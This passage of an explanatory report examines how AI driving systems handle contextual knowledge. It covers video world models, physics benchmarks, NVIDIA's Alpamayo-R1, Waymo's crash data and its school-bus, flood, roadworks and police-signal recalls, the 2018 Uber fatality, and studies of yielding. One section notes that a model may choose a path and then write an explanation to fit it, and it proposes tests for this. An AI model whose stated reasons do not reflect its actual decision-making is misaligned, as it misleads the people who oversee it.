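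VideoWorld 2 was given a picture of an unfamiliar desk and sheet of paper and had to generate a video of the whole folding process. It completed all seven steps in 68.8 percent of attempts. Four ordinary video generators, further trained on the same videos with written descriptions of each step, never got beyond the fourth step. Their pictures looked realistic, but the folding went wrong. When VideoWorld 2's vocabulary was enlarged to 64,000 codes, its success rate fell to 29.4 percent, probably because the codes then also recorded irrelevant details.

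A classifier judged these videos, and the researchers did not test folding with real paper. They did test whether the codes help a machine to act, using a simulated robot arm that had to complete five tasks in a row. The arm completed 2.36 tasks on average when trained only on labelled examples from the simulator, and 2.88 when it had first learned codes from videos of real robots. Learning from unlabelled video evidently carries over to a new setting to some extent, though the robot still needed labelled actions.

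A model that accounts for the child behind the truck has to treat her as still there when she is out of view. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues tested this ability in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), using pairs of clips in which only one shows something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. A model that has learned how objects behave should make a larger prediction error on the impossible clip. V-JEPA, which uses latent prediction, picked out the impossible clip 98 percent of the time on one set of simple scenes. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that answered questions about the clips, did little better than chance.

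Krojer, Komeili and colleagues (2025) used similar pairs to test models that answer questions, in *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*. Both clips in a pair come with the same question and the same two possible answers, but the right answer differs. A model gets credit only if it is right about both, so guessing would score 25 percent on average. People scored 92.9 percent, and the best openly available model scored 40.2 percent. These results are from mid-2025, and later models may well do better.

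These tests are about objects. A model's predictions may account for a hidden child still existing but not for the truck driver being unaware of her, so researchers would need pairs of videos to test that too. In one clip, the driver could walk round the front of the truck before getting in and see the child. In the other, he could come from behind and miss her.

### Driving models that write down their reasons

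A vision-language-action model connects this kind of knowledge to driving. It takes in camera images, can write text, and produces a path for the car to follow. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned about hoods, school buses and roadworks from images and text unrelated to the car. They then train it on recorded driving to produce paths like those of human drivers. They hope its general knowledge will help in situations that rarely appear in the recordings.

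Before it plans a path, NVIDIA's driving model *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes a short explanation of what it is about to do and why. It learned to do this from a dataset of explanations that link drivers' decisions to their causes in the scene. Software wrote many of these explanations, and people helped check them. The dataset supplies the reasons that imitation learning normally lacks.

On difficult cases, the model planned up to 12 percent more accurately than a version that produced only a path. In simulated driving, it also had at least a quarter fewer close encounters with other road users. This benefit is larger than the one Jing and colleagues found when they added annotators' written reasons to the training of a much smaller network. The results don't show that writing explanations while driving caused the improvement, because the explanations also gave the model extra information during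 training. To separate the two effects, researchers could train a model with the explanations and then have it drive without writing any.

A sensible explanation also does not show that the model acted for that reason. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a score for each attempt, to reward explanations that matched the planned path. This improved the match by 37 percent. But a model could also match well by choosing a path first and then writing a reason to fit it. Guo and colleagues likewise caution that the reasoning they read in their study may not be the process that produced the answer.

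One way to check is to change the explanation and keep the images the same. If the model has written "slowing for a pedestrian who may not have seen the car", researchers can replace this with "the pedestrian is waiting for the car to pass" and see whether the planned speed changes. If the speed stays the same, the explanation had little influence on it. Researchers can also edit the video so that the man's hood is down and he is looking at the car. A model that uses what it has learned about hoods should then plan to pass him a little faster, whatever explanation it writes. NVIDIA has released Alpamayo-R1 openly, so researchers outside the company can run both tests.

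## What driverless cars on public roads show

Driverless taxis have covered enough distance for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates the largest American fleet and publishes the most data. Its cars crash far less often than people do in the same cities. They have also made some odd mistakes, and investigations have sometimes shown what a car detected and how its software interpreted it.

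### Crash rates against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with police records of human-driven cars in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Over the same distance, average human drivers would have had roughly the following numbers of crashes:

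| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The comparison counts every crash, regardless of who caused it. This may help explain the smaller reduction in the last row, since a car can do little to stop others from running into it.

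Earlier results were similar. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2024), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over Waymo's first 7.14 million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, found 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments*. Waymo's researchers did much of this work, but they used crash reports that companies must file with the government, and outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculations.

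People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human figures on the assumption that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower. More importantly, the human figures include drivers who were drunk, tired or on the phone, so they don't show how Waymo compares with an experienced driver who is paying attention. The human figures also exclude freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow.

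The rates are much less informative about rare situations. If a type of crash has not occurred in n miles, one can be 95 percent confident only that it happens less than about 3/n times per mile. For Waymo's distance, that limit is once per 90 million miles. About one person dies for every 80 million miles that Americans drive, so average drivers would cause only three or four deaths over the same distance, too few for a firm comparison.

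An overall rate can also hide a particular weakness. Suppose that human drivers would have had 5 injury crashes with children who ran out from behind parked vehicles, and that Waymo's cars had 20. Adding those 15 extra crashes to Waymo's record would lower its overall reduction only from 82 to 81 percent. And if a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, no crash is recorded, and the miles it drives slightly improve the rate.

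### A question about a school bus

American school buses flash red lights and fold out a stop sign while children get on or off. Other drivers have to stop, generally in both directions if the road has no central barrier. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car stopping for such a bus and then driving round it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, said the car passed close to students who were getting off, and opened an investigation on 17 October.

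Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA. Its software is designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. In August 2025 the company released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. When a car was waiting for a school bus, this version sometimes inferred that the car was holding up the bus, and drove on to make way. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this between late September and mid-November, and of no collisions.

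These errors happened because a wrong prediction brought two sensible rules into conflict, and the software followed the wrong rule. Faulty sensors or a missing traffic law can't explain them, since the cars had already recognised the buses and begun to stop. The software arguably lacked context, because an experienced driver knows that a bus with its stop arm out is not waiting for her to move, but engineers could write that knowledge down as a priority between two rules, much like those in van der Ploeg and colleagues' system. Waymo did roughly this, and its corrected software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

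Every car had the new software by 17 November, and on 10 December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software.

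The best-documented incident happened in Austin two months later. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it from video in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. The weather was clear, and the road had two through-lanes in each direction, with no barrier between the eastbound and westbound lanes. The bus flashed its red lights and extended both stop arms.

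An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent westbound lane. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the answer came, a fourth car drove past in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car. The assistant replied "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

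The immediate cause this time was human error. The assistant only had to see the lights and the arms, which required no tacit knowledge or special knowledge of Texas law. The NTSB has not yet determined why the answer was wrong. The assistant may have seen a picture taken between two flashes, though the arms should still have been visible if the picture was clear. The question also suggests some weakness in the car's perception, since the software detected enough to stop the car but not enough to confirm that the signals were on.

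A car can also give an answer too much weight. Suppose its own software puts the probability of an active school bus at 90 percent, and that assistants give the wrong answer 5 percent of the time. After a "No", the probability is still

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32.

If there is a one in three chance that children are getting on, the car should stay stopped and ask someone else. That figure is invented, and the NTSB's report does not explain how Waymo's software combines the answer it receives with its own evidence.

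Imitation learning from the five human drivers on East Oltorf Street that morning would teach a network to drive past school buses. The law is a better guide here than recordings of what people do, which supports Kambhampati's view that developers should tell machines the rules that people can state.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a recall had stopped their school bus safety violations. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's schools had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, as the blog Bot Mutiny reports in *NHTSA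 Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

NHTSA has not established what caused the later incidents. Correcting the rule about priority vehicles could not have prevented all of them, because in the January case the car followed a person's advice.

### Floods, roadworks and police

Waymo owns all its cars, so a recall means that it changes their software or limits where they drive. Its recall filings and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, give the sizes of four more recalls in 2026:

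| Filed | Vehicles | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on driving where and when floods are likely |
| 12 June | 3,871 | Driving into freeway construction zones | New software |
| 19 November | 4,488 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving until a fix is ready |
| 19 November | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | New software |

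Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also issued a recall in July, over an incident at a smoky fire scene. Smoke can blind sensors, but a car may also detect a fire scene without having learned to stay out.

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable but drove on at reduced speed. The sensors had therefore worked. Neither a camera nor an experienced driver can measure the depth of muddy water, but the driver knows she can't and turns round. Waymo's planning software either lacked this knowledge or gave it too little weight.

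The roadworks cases are harder to classify. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs they had not recognised. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes for the Bay Area cases, joined by "and/or": the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it prioritised avoiding other hazards. Prioritising the wrong hazard is a planning error. Failing to recognise the zone could be a sensing error, but the software may also detect every cone and still not mark the lane as closed. Waymo's engineers could tell these cases apart by checking the car's records to see whether the software had listed the cones and whether it had marked the lane as closed.

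By the end of June, all the cars had new software that recognised construction zones better and slowed the car when it might be in one. Even so, Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. No one was hurt in these incidents. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide.

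The recall over hand signals followed a collision. A Waymo car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Drivers know that an order to wait still applies when a passing truck blocks their view of the officer. If the software dropped the order once it could not see the officer, either it lacked that knowledge or it had stopped keeping track of the officer. Suchan and colleagues' program, which keeps track of a cyclist behind a car, addresses only the tracking problem.

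Another incident more plausibly shows missing contextual knowledge. In November 2026, a Waymo car on a California freeway came up behind police who were running a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The Waymo car tried to overtake on the shoulder until the police blocked its way. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, recalls that the manoeuvre puzzled him the first time he encountered it, but that he knew from common sense to stay behind. He argues that driving is a social activity as well as one governed by rules.

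This looks like Collins's collective knowledge, but much of it exists in writing, since California's driver handbook has described the manoeuvre for years. If a driving model is trained on text as well as video, its training data may include such a description, though the model might not act on it. The car's behaviour is also consistent with a planning error, in which the software recognised the police car but treated it as a slow vehicle to pass.

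### Two collisions with people on foot

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. The circumstances were similar to the scene with the child and the truck. NHTSA reported that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries.

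The child was hidden, but the cues that would make an experienced driver expect a child were visible. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human in the same position would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison covers only reactions after the child appeared, not whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph there.

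The car's speed before braking greatly affects its stopping distance. A car that starts to brake after half a second and then slows by 7 m/s every second needs about 8 m to stop from 17 mph, but less than 4 m from 10 mph. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating. If the software slows down near schools at drop-off time and treated 17 mph as slow enough, the question is how cautious it should be. If it took no account of the school, it either lacked knowledge of the context or didn't use it.

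In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crossing. According to the NTSB's final report, from November 2019, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph, which left ample time to stop. It then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go, so it did not recognize that she was walking steadily into the car's path.

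The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing the road outside a pedestrian crossing. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms. The employee in the driver's seat, whose job was to take over, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor safety management.

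Every driver knows that people cross roads away from crossings, but Uber's system lacked this contextual knowledge. In Collins's terms it is relational knowledge, and one sentence in the design requirements would have supplied it. That might not have saved the pedestrian, however, because the unstable classification, the braking delay and the distracted employee would all have remained.

### Giving way without words

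Crash statistics and recalls leave out ordinary awkwardness in traffic, which researchers have studied on video. In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed clips that passengers and owners had posted online of Waymo cars and of cars with Tesla's driver-assistance software. They concentrated on yielding, where road users settle who goes first. People do much of this through movement. For example, drivers offer to let someone cross by slowing down early and decline by continuing to roll.

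In one clip, a family is standing at the kerb of a residential street. A driverless car slows as it approaches, and the adults wave it on. It stops beside them anyway and waits for 11 seconds. When they start to cross, it moves off, and they have to jump back. The car probably detected the family without difficulty. But stopping signalled that they could cross, and the car's later behaviour did not take account of that signal.

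A system that predicts only where people will walk can miss this, because the people are responding to what they think the car means. This is close to the knowledge of eye contact and local custom that Collins considered collective. But a video taken from the passenger seat cannot show whether the software misinterpreted the wave, did not detect it, or detected it and followed a cautious rule. Enthusiasts also chose which clips to upload, and the clips show older software, so they do not show how often such misunderstandings occur now.

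Hannah Pelikan and Malte Jung (2023) tested sounds in live traffic on driverless shuttle buses in Sweden, which kept braking unnecessarily when people came close. Short beeps and bell sounds got people to move away, while longer jingles drew attention to the bus and invited people to interact with it. The experiment suggests that making a vehicle's intentions easier to read could modestly reduce some of these problems, without the vehicle having to work out every unspoken signal.

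Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries suggests that this kind of hesitation mostly causes delay and frustration. It may also contribute to collisions from behind, where Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest, but the published figures do not show why the cars behind failed to stop.

### Restricted areas, remote advice and software updates

Since operators cannot give their cars everything an experienced driver knows, they reduce how often the cars need that knowledge. They do this by limiting the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. Waymo first responded to the flood by narrowing this domain, changing the cars' maps and keeping the cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. This resembles Autor's environmental control, except that Waymo avoids difficult surroundings instead of simplifying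 them.

A restriction works only if someone can predict where or when the danger will arise. Floods follow rain, and road authorities announce planned construction, but a rolling roadblock or a man with his hood up can appear without warning on roads where the car is supposed to drive. Restrictions also lose companies money and customers. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools while students were arriving and leaving, and that the company declined.

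Remote assistance covers some of the remaining gaps. In Waymo's service, a remote human advises the car, which continues to drive itself. This advice can supply context that labels leave out, since a person watching the video may see at once that a crowd is waiting for a parade. However, the software has to detect that it needs help. It requested help with the school bus, but if it classifies a roadblock as slow traffic, nothing prompts a request. Advice also takes time to arrive, so it can help a stationary car but could not have helped the one in Santa Monica.

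The wording of the question matters too. An assistant can answer "Is this a school bus with active signals?" with a quick yes or no, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether the assistant was unsure. Answering "Is it safe and legal to pass, and why?" would take longer, but the assistant would have to look at more of the scene. Waymo could test the two wordings by showing assistants recorded scenes with known answers, including buses whose lights are between flashes, and counting the errors for each.

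Growth will make remote assistance harder to run. InsideEVs, which published Hogan's article, has reported that Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, more than four times the number in the November recalls. If each car drives as much as it does today, a situation that the fleet now encounters once a week would occur more than four times a week, and someone would have to answer each request for help.

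A single software update can correct an error in every car. Waymo decided on the school-bus fix on 30 October 2025 and had installed it throughout the fleet by 17 November. No authority could retrain every human driver in under three weeks. But an earlier update had also spread the error to the whole fleet. Human drivers misread rows of cones one at a time and for different reasons, whereas seven Waymo cars drove into the same kind of closure on a single day.

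Developers can reduce this risk by replaying earlier incidents in simulation before they release a new version, but this tests only recorded situations. An update also fixes the cause engineers have identified, which may not be the only one. The June freeway software was meant to keep cars out of construction zones, but by November they were driving into closed lanes again.
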